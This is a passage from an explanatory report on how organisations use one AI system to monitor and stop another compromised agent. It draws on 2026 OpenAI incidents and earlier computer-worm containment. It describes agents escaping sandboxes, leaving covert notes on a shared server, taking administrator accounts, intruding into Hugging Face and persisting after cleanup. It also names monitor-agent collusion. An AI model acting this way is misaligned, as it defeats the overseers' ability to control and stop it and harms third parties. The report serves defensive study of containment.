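# Using one AI system to contain another after a compromise

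## What does it mean for one AI system to contain another?

In computer security, containment means stopping an ongoing incident from growing. People have traditionally done this with the help of software. But when an incident comes from an AI system that acts by itself, at machine speed and at any hour, people may respond too late. Some organisations therefore give a second AI system the power to cut the first one off.

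Suppose a freight company runs an AI system overnight to settle invoices, with credentials to read the billing database, issue refunds and email customers. At 2.40 a.m. the system starts exporting customer records that it doesn't need for any invoice, and a few seconds later it sends refunds to accounts nobody at the company would recognise. The staff are asleep, but a second AI system, which monitors everything the first one does, flags the exports. What happens in the next minute or so determines whether the company loses forty records or its whole customer list.

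The freight company is invented, but the speed is realistic. In April 2026, according to Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of the company PocketOS and then the backups. An on-call engineer who needs fifteen minutes to wake up, log in and read an alert would take a hundred times as long.

The invoice system is an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, uses much the same definition but emphasises agents that make decisions as conditions change. A monitor is an AI system that reads an agent's activity and raises an alert. It becomes a containing system when it can order the agent stopped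 or isolated, not just page an engineer.

Many writers also use "containment" for restrictions placed on an agent in advance, such as a sandbox (a closed-off test environment) or a blocked internet connection. Those restrictions are prevention. Here, "containment" means the response after prevention has failed and before anyone repairs the damage.

### Two kinds of compromise

An agent is compromised when an attacker has taken it over or when it acts against its instructions on its own. Someone may have compromised the invoice agent through prompt injection, by hiding text in an invoice that the agent mistook for an instruction. Or the agent may have started the exports on its own while pursuing a goal it had misread.

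The second possibility has already occurred in testing. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to contribute malicious code to a public software project. No attacker had told the agents to take these actions, and they did not have to escape the sandbox.

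US agencies distinguish between the two kinds. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. (NIST is the US standards institute, the NSA is the signals intelligence agency, and CISA helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.) Actions that result from a prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor count as instructed, so the agencies do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. NIST staff proposed a similar division at a workshop on incident response, with one workstream for attacks on AI systems and another for AI misuse and malfunction.

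The distinction is of little use at 2.41 a.m. The monitor sees exports and refunds, which look the same whoever wanted them. Finding the cause means going through logs, inputs and earlier sessions, which can take days, and the agent is exporting records now. In both cases the agent also does the harm using the credentials it holds, so the same action interrupts it.

The cause of the compromise starts to matter once the agent has stopped. If an attacker took over the agent, they may still have a way in and may have copied the credentials. If the agent misbehaved on its own, there is no intruder to remove, but every other agent that runs on the same model and does similar work may have the same problem.

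### Containment in the order of an incident

Security teams usually work through an incident in five stages: prepare, detect, contain, remove, recover. At the freight company, preparation means knowing what the invoice agent can access. Detection is the monitor's alert. Containment stops the exports. Removal eliminates their cause, perhaps a poisoned invoice or badly set permissions, and recovery reverses the refunds and puts a working agent back in service. Containment comes before removal because the exports can be stopped before anyone knows what caused them.

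Containment depends heavily on preparation. Saul (2026), who manages the incident response team for customers of Amazon Web Services, advises companies to list an agent's keys, service accounts and delegation tokens (passes that let one system act on behalf of another) before anything goes wrong. Saul also wants them to decide in advance what they can isolate without breaking production, and to work out the consequences of doing nothing. A team without that list has a crude choice at 2.41 between leaving the agent running and shutting down everything it might have touched. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, similarly warns that operators who cannot see how far an AI incident reaches may suspend far more of the system than they need to.

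### The four steps

Containment itself breaks down into an alert, a decision, enforcement and release.

The case for using AI is strongest at the alert step. A fixed rule can flag any refund above $10,000, but telling whether an export of customer records is a theft or the monthly backup requires context. There is also far too much activity for people to read. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October 2026 that leading AI companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models during testing. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Painter attributed this to the volume of data. A monitor can raise a false alarm about a healthy agent or miss a compromised one.

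The next step is to decide whether the alert justifies a stop and which agents to stop. The stop could cover the invoice agent alone, every agent that shares its credentials, or every agent on the same model. An AI system or an available person can make this decision, or a rule written in advance can determine it ("two alerts within a minute, isolate the agent"). Most of the argument about containing systems is about this step, because it is where involving a person causes the most delay and arguably adds the most judgement.

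Enforcement carries out the decision by revoking credentials, blocking network traffic or halting the process. Simple software can do all of this, and probably should. Brooker (2026), a software engineer, argues that the right control on an agent is a "strong, deterministic, exact" layer outside it that limits which tools it can call. In Brooker's view, careful prompting and alignment training help an agent do its job well but are not enough for safety, because people build agents for their flexibility. Brooker is writing about everyday permissions rather than emergency stops, but the same reasoning applies to both. Revoking a key takes no judgement, so using a language model for this step adds a way to fail and little benefit. An AI system can therefore contain another by making the decision and leaving simple software to enforce it.

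The alert-to-stop time is the time between the alert and the moment the agent can no longer act. It consists of the time taken to make the decision and the time taken to enforce it.

People often forget to plan for release. If the company has isolated the agent but might let it back, the agent is in quarantine, and somebody has to decide whether to end the quarantine or make it permanent. The only reason to hurry is that the agent is idle, so a person can spend an hour reading the logs. An AI system can gather the evidence and recommend a decision, but there's little reason to let it release an agent without human approval, except perhaps where false alarms are too frequent for people to review every case.

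### Why ending the process may not be enough

The company can stop the invoice agent's next action by ending its process, the running program on the company's server, but much of the incident may continue.

Stopping a compromised agent leaves its credentials valid until somebody revokes them. An attacker who has copied them no longer needs the agent. If the agent has passed a delegation token to another service, that service can keep using the token. Large agent systems also include sub-agents, each working on part of the task, and stopping the parent does not necessarily stop them.

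A containing system also has to freeze the agent's saved run and the restart mechanism along with the process. Operators of long tasks save an agent's progress at intervals so that a crash at hour nine does not lose the first eight hours of work. Many also run software that restarts any process that dies. That software can treat a deliberate stop as a crash, so at 2.42 the invoice agent may be back at work from its last saved state, with the same hidden text or mistaken goal still in its memory.

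Other agents may also have already used the compromised agent's output. A reporting agent may have copied the false refunds into the night's accounts, in which case stopping the compromised agent will not remove those copies.

Another advantage of isolation over killing the process is that it can preserve the agent's working state for investigators, who will want to know which kind of compromise occurred.

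### What the US agencies advised in October 2026

NIST, NSA and CISA published their practices after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed over the summer that their models had left test environments and broken into real organisations' systems. The ten voluntary practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say they may also suit companies that deploy such agents. The agencies use "SI", for super intelligence, where most people write AI.

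Several of the preparatory measures correspond closely to the four steps. The agencies want companies to have a written policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, and infrastructure that enforces it automatically, so part of the decision is made before the incident. They also want mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate" an agent's activity after an incident or a near-miss. To address the problem of a process that restarts after being terminated, they ask companies to use single-use infrastructure where possible, restrict communication between agents to intended channels, and map the ways an agent could persist, with particular attention to channels for copying model weights or running a model unmonitored. For the first and last steps, they ask companies to validate and secure their monitors, and to verify and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume.

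It is less clear how much of this the agencies would leave to AI. Johnson reads the guidance as a caution against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain other models, but the passage quoted in support covers only the testing of control measures, by both humans and AI systems, before a company uses them. Johnson also reports a call for executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, which would give humans a role in decisions about release and the broadest stoppages.

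The advice follows similar guidance from May 2026, in which ASD's ACSC (Australia's cyber security centre), CISA, the NSA and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom told organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. The October practices set out a procedure for doing this, at least for the laboratories.

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* that the playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. The playbook's text partly supports this objection. The agencies ask companies to set up channels through which affected third parties can report incidents, and one of the ten practices is to coordinate with those parties. But these measures are all voluntary and depend on the company that owns the agent. An outside firm that finds another company's agent on its servers can block traffic and change its own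 passwords, but it cannot order the agent stopped and may not know whom to contact. The victim may well be the first to notice the agent, so the company that owns it could miss the first alert if nobody monitors the reporting channel at night. Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that CISA has since issued new guidance for defenders, as government agencies and critical infrastructure face more AI-driven attacks.

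### Containing is not controlling

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit that works on security risks from new technology, raises a different complaint. The laboratories moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do, and that nobody can contain or control what they cannot see.

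*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines "loss of control" in a fairly standard way, as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. A company controls the invoice agent if the agent settles invoices and leaves the customer list alone. If the agent starts exporting the list and is stopped after forty records, the company has contained it. A company could be very good at containment and hopeless at control, with an agent that misbehaves every night and a containing system that always catches it.

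Verma's point about detection is more serious, because the alert is the first of the four steps. If detection misses a compromise, the decision and enforcement steps never happen, however fast enforcement could be. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades the problem on a scale that includes strategic concealment at level 4 and, at level 5, control mechanisms so compromised that few containment options remain. Containing systems are probably most useful below those levels, against agents that do damage quickly and in plain view. Those cases still account for a lot of damage, including the nine-second incident at PocketOS, so the argument seems to be against relying on containment alone, not against building it.

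A containing system offers speed, but it has three drawbacks. First, it will sometimes stop healthy agents, depriving people and services of work they need (collateral lockout). Second, it can make mistakes, break down or be taken over by an attacker, and its designers have to choose whether agents then stop (fail closed) or carry on (fail open). Third, because both systems are AI, possibly built on the same model, the containing system might knowingly help the agent it is supposed to stop (collusion).

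## How is a running AI agent stopped today, and has it worked?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was slow to stop its own agents twice in 2026, even though it owns both the models and the computers they run on, which should make stopping them easy. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and datasets. In September an agent in training reached the public internet. OpenAI's accounts of both incidents include dates and times, so readers can see whether the alert, the decision, the enforcement or the release caused the delay. The company has since changed its rules on when staff should stop an agent and built a central off switch for its research models.

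### The July incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. It ran the agents in a sandbox with some safeguards switched off to see what the models could do without them. The agents could reach Artifactory, a store of software packages that many research jobs shared. Agents from separate runs, which were supposed to work independently, began leaving each other notes there.

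OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that an internal team noticed the notes early, around May 26, along with some forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

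The alert worked, but the staff made the wrong decision about it. This was probably partly because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, which makes an alert from one easy to explain away. The staff also lacked information. Even a week later, according to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. The agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before the alert. If the staff had stopped the run on June 27, the agents would have held that access for about one day instead of nine.

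Late on July 4 the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and took it down. Another alert followed, and this time responders found the administrator access. OpenAI took the service offline on July 5, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Responders had opened the incident at 19:50 (all July times are UTC), and a rebuilt Artifactory was online by 01:16 the next morning, less than five and a half hours later. The rebuilt service blocked the routes responders knew about, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed on July 6.

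This was fast and mostly followed standard practice, but it held for just under 47 hours after the rebuild. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 on July 8. By that afternoon they had a new message board.

The problem came back even though these agents were newly started rather than restored from a saved state. OpenAI had cleaned the server, but the new agents ran on the same models and faced the same tasks, some of which may have been impossible. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A new agent stuck on one of them had the same reason as earlier agents to look for another way to get the answer. The research model behind most of the activity had also gone through training while the earlier message board was up, and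 rebuilding a server doesn't change what a model has learned.

OpenAI therefore made a mistake in early July when it let the agents back once it had fixed the server, because it had treated the incident as a compromised server.

### What Hugging Face could do

The intrusion at Hugging Face followed within days. An agent first ran a command on one of the company's servers at 16:07 on July 11. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one server to having administrator access across several clusters, or groups of machines managed together. By July 13, they had run code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

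Hugging Face found the intrusion without OpenAI's help and disclosed it on July 16. It defended itself with GLM 5.2, an AI model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to a headline listed in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20 about stolen credentials, it had already replaced two of them. It had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the outside account where the agents were storing files.

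An AI model on the victim's side can speed up detection and investigation, but it can contain only part of an incident like this. Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its own machines but could not stop them from running, because they ran at OpenAI. OpenAI didn't yet know the agents were its own. It had written to Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

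### What OpenAI finally stopped

The incident ended after a monitoring tool detected unusual activity on July 19 inside OpenAI's own research infrastructure, where agents had by then gained administrator control of a cloud cluster. In the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six workloads the agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories they used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had set up for themselves. This time OpenAI also stopped the active ExploitGym runs and then blocked new ones from starting, which it had not done two weeks earlier. It wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew to be compromised and began to rebuild the whole cluster, including its database and storage.

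Stopping the models took longer. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down every job using the family of research models involved, and the company had locked down the weights (the files that hold a trained model). On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On July 29 it shut down another saved version from the same family, which was little used and which the earlier sweep had missed. OpenAI had full control of its own machines, and it still needed nine days from the first stop to find every copy in use.

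OpenAI stopped the evaluations 23 days after the June 27 alert and no more than about a day after the July 19 alert. The stop came a week after the main intrusion at Hugging Face, so it did not limit the damage there, but it probably did limit the damage at OpenAI.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, even a slow human response would have been fast enough. But the June 27 alert also reached the right people in time, and they let the run continue. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

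### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's first remedy was aimed at that decision. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are "expected to pause the activity".

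Under the new rule, on-call staff need a conclusive reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it and didn't think they had one. Explaining that the run is a hacking test, and that hacking tests look like this, would probably not be enough. The rule also makes the decision easier for on-call staff, who no longer have to be confident that something is wrong before interrupting an expensive experiment.

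The 30 minutes are only part of the delay, because OpenAI also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces the activity. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour even if everyone meets their targets. Whether that is soon enough depends on how fast the agent works. The July agents needed most of 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's clusters, so stopping them after one hour would have prevented much of the spread. A deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds, would be over long before anyone received an alert.

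The rule also depends on people doing what the company expects. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the July incident that it was working on a backstop that would automatically end an evaluation if the people it paged did not respond within a short time.

The new monitoring covers far more activity than the old. OpenAI now requires it for all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which the model has tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in July. For Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI was preparing at the time, OpenAI requires monitoring for every use in which the model has tools. It added the Astra requirement on August 7, after concluding that the model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities.

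Coverage on this scale takes a lot of computing power, because other AI systems have to examine what the agents do. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, meaning the compute used to run trained models. If a group of agents keeps 1,000 chips busy, monitoring them takes the equivalent of about 200 more. The figure varies a lot between jobs. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say how much of its total compute it monitors. The total overhead is therefore unknown. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers.

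Nearly all of that money buys the alert. Marking a job as stopped costs almost nothing in compute, whatever it costs in lost work.

An overhead of a fifth is large for a company that is always short of chips. But the July incident also led OpenAI to halt reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. Compared with those delays, the overhead looks like a reasonable precaution, provided that the alerts lead to stops.

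### September 20

A month after OpenAI published the rule, an agent in a training run got out of its sandbox onto the public internet and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the intervals from the company's incident report. On the clock, they work out like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| about 9:50 | The agent's first successful query to the chatbot |
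| 10:02 | The monitoring system raises an alert |
| 10:05 | A staff member acknowledges the alert |
| 10:32 | Thirty minutes have passed since the alert |
| 12:34 | Staff stop the run by hand |

Detection was quick, and at least one person at OpenAI knew about the alert about three minutes after it was raised. Stopping the agent took another 149 minutes, which made the alert-to-stop time 152 minutes.

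OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically. It didn't, and the staff were unsure whether the automatic stop applied to this type of alert. If it did, a safety mechanism had just failed and somebody needed to end the run immediately; otherwise, it meant very little that the run was still going. With no automatic stop at all, the staff would have known that ending the run was their job, and they might well have done it sooner.

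An agent on the open internet looks like a violation of a critical security boundary. If OpenAI classed it as one, the August rule required staff to pause the run by about 10:32 unless they could show that the alert was false. The run went on for another two hours. According to Stan, this was the company's first incident of the kind since July, so the rule seems to have failed the first time it was seriously tested.

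The known harm was small because the agent was asking a chatbot questions. But an agent with other aims could have done a lot in two and a half hours, which is about a fifth of the time the July agents needed to get from one Hugging Face server to administrator access across several clusters.

OpenAI's reaction was much broader than the incident. It paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models and said it would not resume training the model involved. The company had other reasons for caution. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that it had disclosed cases of agents accessing government websites without authorisation. On September 28 it also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks and, in the words of its head of safety systems, "didn't quite meet the bar". The same day,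 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

Still, the size of the pause is some evidence of the value of a dependable stop. A company that can reliably end one run within a minute can reasonably leave the others going while it investigates. OpenAI had just learned that it couldn't count on stopping a run that quickly.

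Politicians were already interested in off switches. After the July incident, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the US Secretary of Homeland Security order a dangerous system slowed or shut down. Senator John Kennedy proposed a bill that would leave the switch with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. Two days before the September incident, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order for the state to push for a regularly tested emergency shutdown mechanism on the most advanced models. Regular testing is the part most relevant to what happened at OpenAI, where nobody on duty knew what the company's automatic stop covered.

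Stan also reports a more basic objection from experts: large models run in many data centres, which engineers design to have no single point of failure, and the developer may not control all of them. A switch that has to reach every machine will tend to miss some, as OpenAI's sweep did in July.

### How Control Room works

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a system that gets around part of this problem. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every job using a model across the company's research infrastructure and can stop any of them. The stop works in four steps:

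1. Each job has an ID. A job might be a training run, an evaluation or a batch of data processing, and Control Room keeps track of them all.
2. Whenever an agent in the job needs the model's next output, the request goes to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks that the job's ID still has permission before it produces anything.
3. If something goes wrong, a person or the monitoring system marks the ID as terminated.
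4. The engine refuses the job's next request after it picks up the mark. All output for the job ends within 35 seconds of the decision to stop it.

*OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), adds that the monitoring models can raise an alert or pause a job directly, depending on the risk. Together, the monitoring and Control Room make up a full containment system, because an AI system can decide to pause a job and plain software carries out the decision by looking up an ID, much as Brooker's argument would suggest.

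The check sits in the engine because an agent needs the model's output from the engine for every step. An agent works in a loop: the model produces an instruction, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model for the next instruction. The agent still needs the engine if it has reached another machine or if another program keeps restarting its process, and so do any sub-agents it has started under the same ID.

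The alternative is to stop the agent in its sandbox, but that stop is only as trustworthy as the machines it relies on, and by July 19 agents had administrator control over parts of the infrastructure that held them. A check in the engine relies on a separate system, which could also have flaws, but an agent would have to compromise it as well.

The 35-second delay comes from a cache, a store of recent answers. The engine can reuse a recent answer from Control Room for a short time rather than checking every request. If somebody terminates a job a second after the engine confirms its permission, the engine may go on serving the job until the stored answer expires. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay and wants the stop to become immediate. The engine would then presumably have to consult Control Room more often and depend on it more heavily.

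The thirty-five seconds also covers only the enforcement part of the alert-to-stop time. If the monitoring system marks the job without waiting for a person, the decision adds almost no time. On September 20, that would have ended the run by 10:03. A staff member who decided to stop the job on acknowledging the alert could have ended it by 10:06. But Control Room would have made little difference to people who spent two and a half hours unsure whether they needed to act. A list of the alerts that trigger an automatic stop, and a drill to confirm that the stop works, would have helped them more.

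The same goes for June 27, when the staff could have ended the run and chose not to. Control Room might have helped more at the end of July, when OpenAI had no register of every job that used a model and overlooked a little-used version for several days.

An agent as fast as the one at PocketOS would still beat it, with 26 seconds to spare.

OpenAI says that Control Room is connected to every research job that runs a model. OpenAI also designed it to fail closed, meaning that the engine refuses requests if Control Room breaks down, though this carries its own risks. According to the Phoenix article, the fail-closed design covers all research jobs on frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to the rest.

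Cutting off the model's output, like ending the process, leaves copied passwords valid. Programs the agent has already started can keep running without the model because they are ordinary software, and accounts it has created remain. In July the responders had to remove 22 such accounts, and they would have had to do so even with Control Room. The check also doesn't apply to a copy of the model that someone runs on another engine.

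### Agents that customers run

Control Room is for OpenAI's own research. Most companies that use OpenAI's models do so through the API, an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model and receives its output. The invented freight company with the invoice agent might well do the same. 凤凰网 reports that, according to OpenAI, the company's public services are more centralised in design and already have their own ways to take a model offline and handle emergencies.

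OpenAI has much the same power to stop the model in its research clusters and behind its API. It can refuse an API customer's next request, suspend the account or withdraw the model. In its research clusters, OpenAI also owns the sandbox, the credentials and the network, so after stopping an agent it can wipe the machine and revoke the keys. When a customer runs an agent through the API, the customer owns all of these. If the model outputs an instruction to issue a refund, the freight company's software issues it from the company's own server, using the company's credentials.

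OpenAI can therefore stop an agent through the API only after seeing a worrying request or output, and by then the customer's software may have carried out the instruction. If OpenAI cuts the invoice agent off at 2.41 a.m., the agent will get no further instructions, but the forty records have already been exported and the refunds are in strangers' accounts. OpenAI can't reverse the refunds or revoke a password to somebody else's billing database. It may not even be able to tell that the export was wrong, because that depends on what the freight company asked for.

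Control Room doesn't undo completed actions either. But when OpenAI stops a research job, its own staff can start cleaning up right away. A customer whose agent is stopped may not find out until its invoices go unpaid.

OpenAI has safeguards that act earlier. For standard customers, it tries to detect dangerous cybersecurity tasks and block them before they reach the model. That helps against a user who asks for an attack, but less with an invoice agent that starts from a harmless request. The "auto-review" mode in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is closer to what a customer running such an agent needs. A second model reviews any action that requires elevated permissions before the software carries it out, and then either blocks the action or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on records of the July incident, OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions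 in every run tested.

This kind of review prevents bad actions rather than containing them. It happens before the action, so there is nothing to undo, but it slows the agent at each step that needs review. If a bad action gets through, the freight company still needs a way to stop its own agent and revoke its own keys, and it can't leave that to OpenAI.

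## What did the containment of computer worms teach?

Long before AI agents existed, network staff had to stop computer worms, which spread faster than staff could follow, often through computers they did not control. A worm is a program that copies itself across a network without a user's help. It typically enters through a flaw in software that many machines run, and each newly infected machine searches for others with the same flaw. A virus, as usually defined, spreads only when a person does something, such as opening a file.

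The first worms had useful jobs. In 1982 John Shoch and Jon Hupp, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wrote several that moved around a local network doing maintenance. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) traces the name to a "tapeworm" program in a John Brunner novel. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002) says researchers dropped the idea of worms as tools once they saw how badly a malfunctioning one could behave. In 2003 somebody tried using a worm as a tool again, and the results bear directly on containment.

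### Morris: cutting off the cure

Just after 5 p.m. Eastern time on November 2, 1988, a worm written by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, began to spread across the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. By midnight it had reached Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Maryland. It destroyed no data, but the code meant to stop it from infecting the same machine repeatedly didn't work properly, so copies piled up until some machines could do nothing but run them.

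Nobody knows how many machines the Morris worm infected, though the press settled on 6,000. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, trace this number to a guess that the worm had infected 10% of the 2,000 machines at MIT, where they worked. Reporters then applied the same percentage to the whole internet.

Programmers at Berkeley had a first set of countermeasures ready by about 5 a.m., less than 12 hours after the worm appeared. They sent out the fix over the same network the worm was using, but many sites had already disconnected from it. Spafford reports in *The Internet Worm* (1989) that these attempts at quarantine slowed the spread of the fix.

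Turning off mail was the worst of the quick reactions. The idea made sense because the worm spread partly through the program that handled mail, but it had other ways in, so a site without mail could still be infected. Its staff, and the sites that relied on it to pass mail on, also stopped receiving messages about how to get rid of the worm. At 3.34 a.m. on Thursday, Andy Sudduth of Harvard anonymously posted a warning with three steps that would prevent further infection. The message's headers show that it reached MIT 50 hours later, at 5.59 a.m. on Saturday, when the crisis was over.

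Eichin and Rochlis rate disconnecting completely from the network as very effective against the worm and simple to do, though frequently inconvenient. A disconnected site could neither fetch repairs nor report what it had learned. MIT and Berkeley never cut their outside connections, so they could exchange findings and code through the night.

Keith Bostic of Berkeley suggested a better measure in a message posted at 5.58 a.m. The worm had to compile part of itself from source code into a running program on every machine it entered, so Bostic proposed renaming the compiler. This annoyed users much less than losing the network did, and it blocked the worm however it had got in, including by routes that nobody had yet discovered. OpenAI's Control Room works on much the same principle, since it withholds the model output that an agent needs for every step.

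Reconnecting the sites took far longer than disconnecting them. Spafford found that some were still off the internet more than three weeks later. Few staff knew whom to call at another university at 3 a.m., or how to check that someone on the phone was really from MIT. The US defence research agency DARPA soon set up the Computer Emergency Response Team to coordinate responses to such emergencies.

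Anyone who isolates a compromised agent should keep one channel open that staff can use and the agent can't, and should decide beforehand who will end the isolation.

### Code Red: stopped but not repaired

Code Red infected web servers that ran Microsoft's software. Microsoft had issued a patch on June 26, 2001, more than two weeks before the worm's first version appeared. That version spread slowly because every copy worked through the same list of addresses. Around 10:00 UTC on July 19, a version without this mistake began to spread. It infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, and the number of infected machines doubled about every 37 minutes.

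That pace gave staff some hours to react. Many of them blocked port 80, the channel that carries ordinary web traffic, or filtered out requests that contained the worm's text. Some blocked outgoing web connections from machines already infected. Moore and colleagues found that these manual quarantines gave limited protection to parts of the internet but did not stop the worm.

One filter also disrupted research on the worm. Moore, Shannon and Brown were monitoring the worm through a large block of unused addresses, where any traffic was suspicious. At 16:30 UTC, a filter that staff had installed on a campus router to relieve congestion cut off all outside traffic to that block. The researchers lost their detailed record at about the time infections peaked and had to reconstruct the rest from a sampled backup. Designers of containment actions for AI agents should probably consider how those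 actions will affect the logs.

The outbreak ended at midnight UTC because the worm's author had programmed it to stop spreading on the 20th of each month and attack a White House website instead.

Restarting a machine removed the worm from memory but did not fix the flaw. On July 19, so many infected machines were searching for computers to infect that some caught the worm while their owners were installing the patch.

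The worm was due to start spreading again on August 1. Owners had 12 days to act, and news coverage was heavy. A daily survey of 10,000 of the original victims found that the number with the patch rose by an average of only 1.5% a day in the last week of July. The patched share climbed from 32% to 64% only after the worm infected about 275,000 machines on August 1.

Some of these owners probably did not know they had anything to patch. The number of infected machines rose at around 8 a.m. local time and fell in the evening, which is odd for web servers, which companies leave on all night. The researchers suspected that many were office PCs whose users did not know they were running a web server. The parts of the internet with the most machines infected at once, as many as 200 each, belonged to Microsoft.

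Containment gives people time to make repairs, but in late July 2001 most owners of vulnerable computers didn't use that time to fix them. OpenAI made a similar mistake in July 2026 when it restarted its evaluations while the cause of the problem was still present.

### Slammer: over before anyone could act

The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on January 25, 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Within 10 minutes, the worm had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines. The same team's fuller account, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), reports that it infected at least 75,000 machines in total.

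Slammer and Code Red both picked addresses at random. But Code Red had to open a connection and wait for an answer before it could send itself, and most addresses never answered. Slammer fit in a single 404-byte packet, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. Slammer's growth slowed after about three minutes, mainly because it had used up the bandwidth of the networks it was travelling on.

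People responded quickly by human standards. Within an hour, many sites had blocked UDP port 1434, the channel that Slammer used. The worm was unusually easy to filter because its packets were simple to recognise and hardly any important internet traffic used that port, so the block stopped almost nothing else. Blocking the port relieved the congestion, which was causing the harm. The worm carried no destructive code, but its traffic had disrupted Bank of America cash machines, flights and the emergency-call terminals in Bellevue, Washington.

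The response to Slammer came in time to restore the networks, but the filters did not limit the number of infected machines, because the worm had reached nearly all of them before the first filter went up. Whether containment succeeded therefore depends on which harm is being considered. If the worm had used the port for web pages, blocking that port might have done more damage than the worm did.

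Moore, Paxson and colleagues also warn that a worm could have been worse than Slammer if it had stopped sending packets after 10 minutes. Everybody noticed Slammer because it never stopped. With a quieter worm, defenders might have needed hours or days to identify the attack, while its author kept tens of thousands of machines for later use. Verma has much the same worry about undetected AI agents.

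The team concluded that worm defences had to be automatic. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2003) agreed. In *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense*, they proposed isolating any machine that looked suspicious and releasing it after a short time, even if nobody had inspected it.

### Welchia: a worm against a worm

Later that year, somebody tried an automatic defence without asking permission. A worm called Blaster started spreading through a flaw in Windows on August 11, 2003. The antivirus company Symantec later counted more than 572,000 infections, according to Internet News' *Blaster 'Fixer' Worm Sprouts New Versions*. On August 18, a second worm, Welchia, began using the same flaw to enter computers and remove Blaster.

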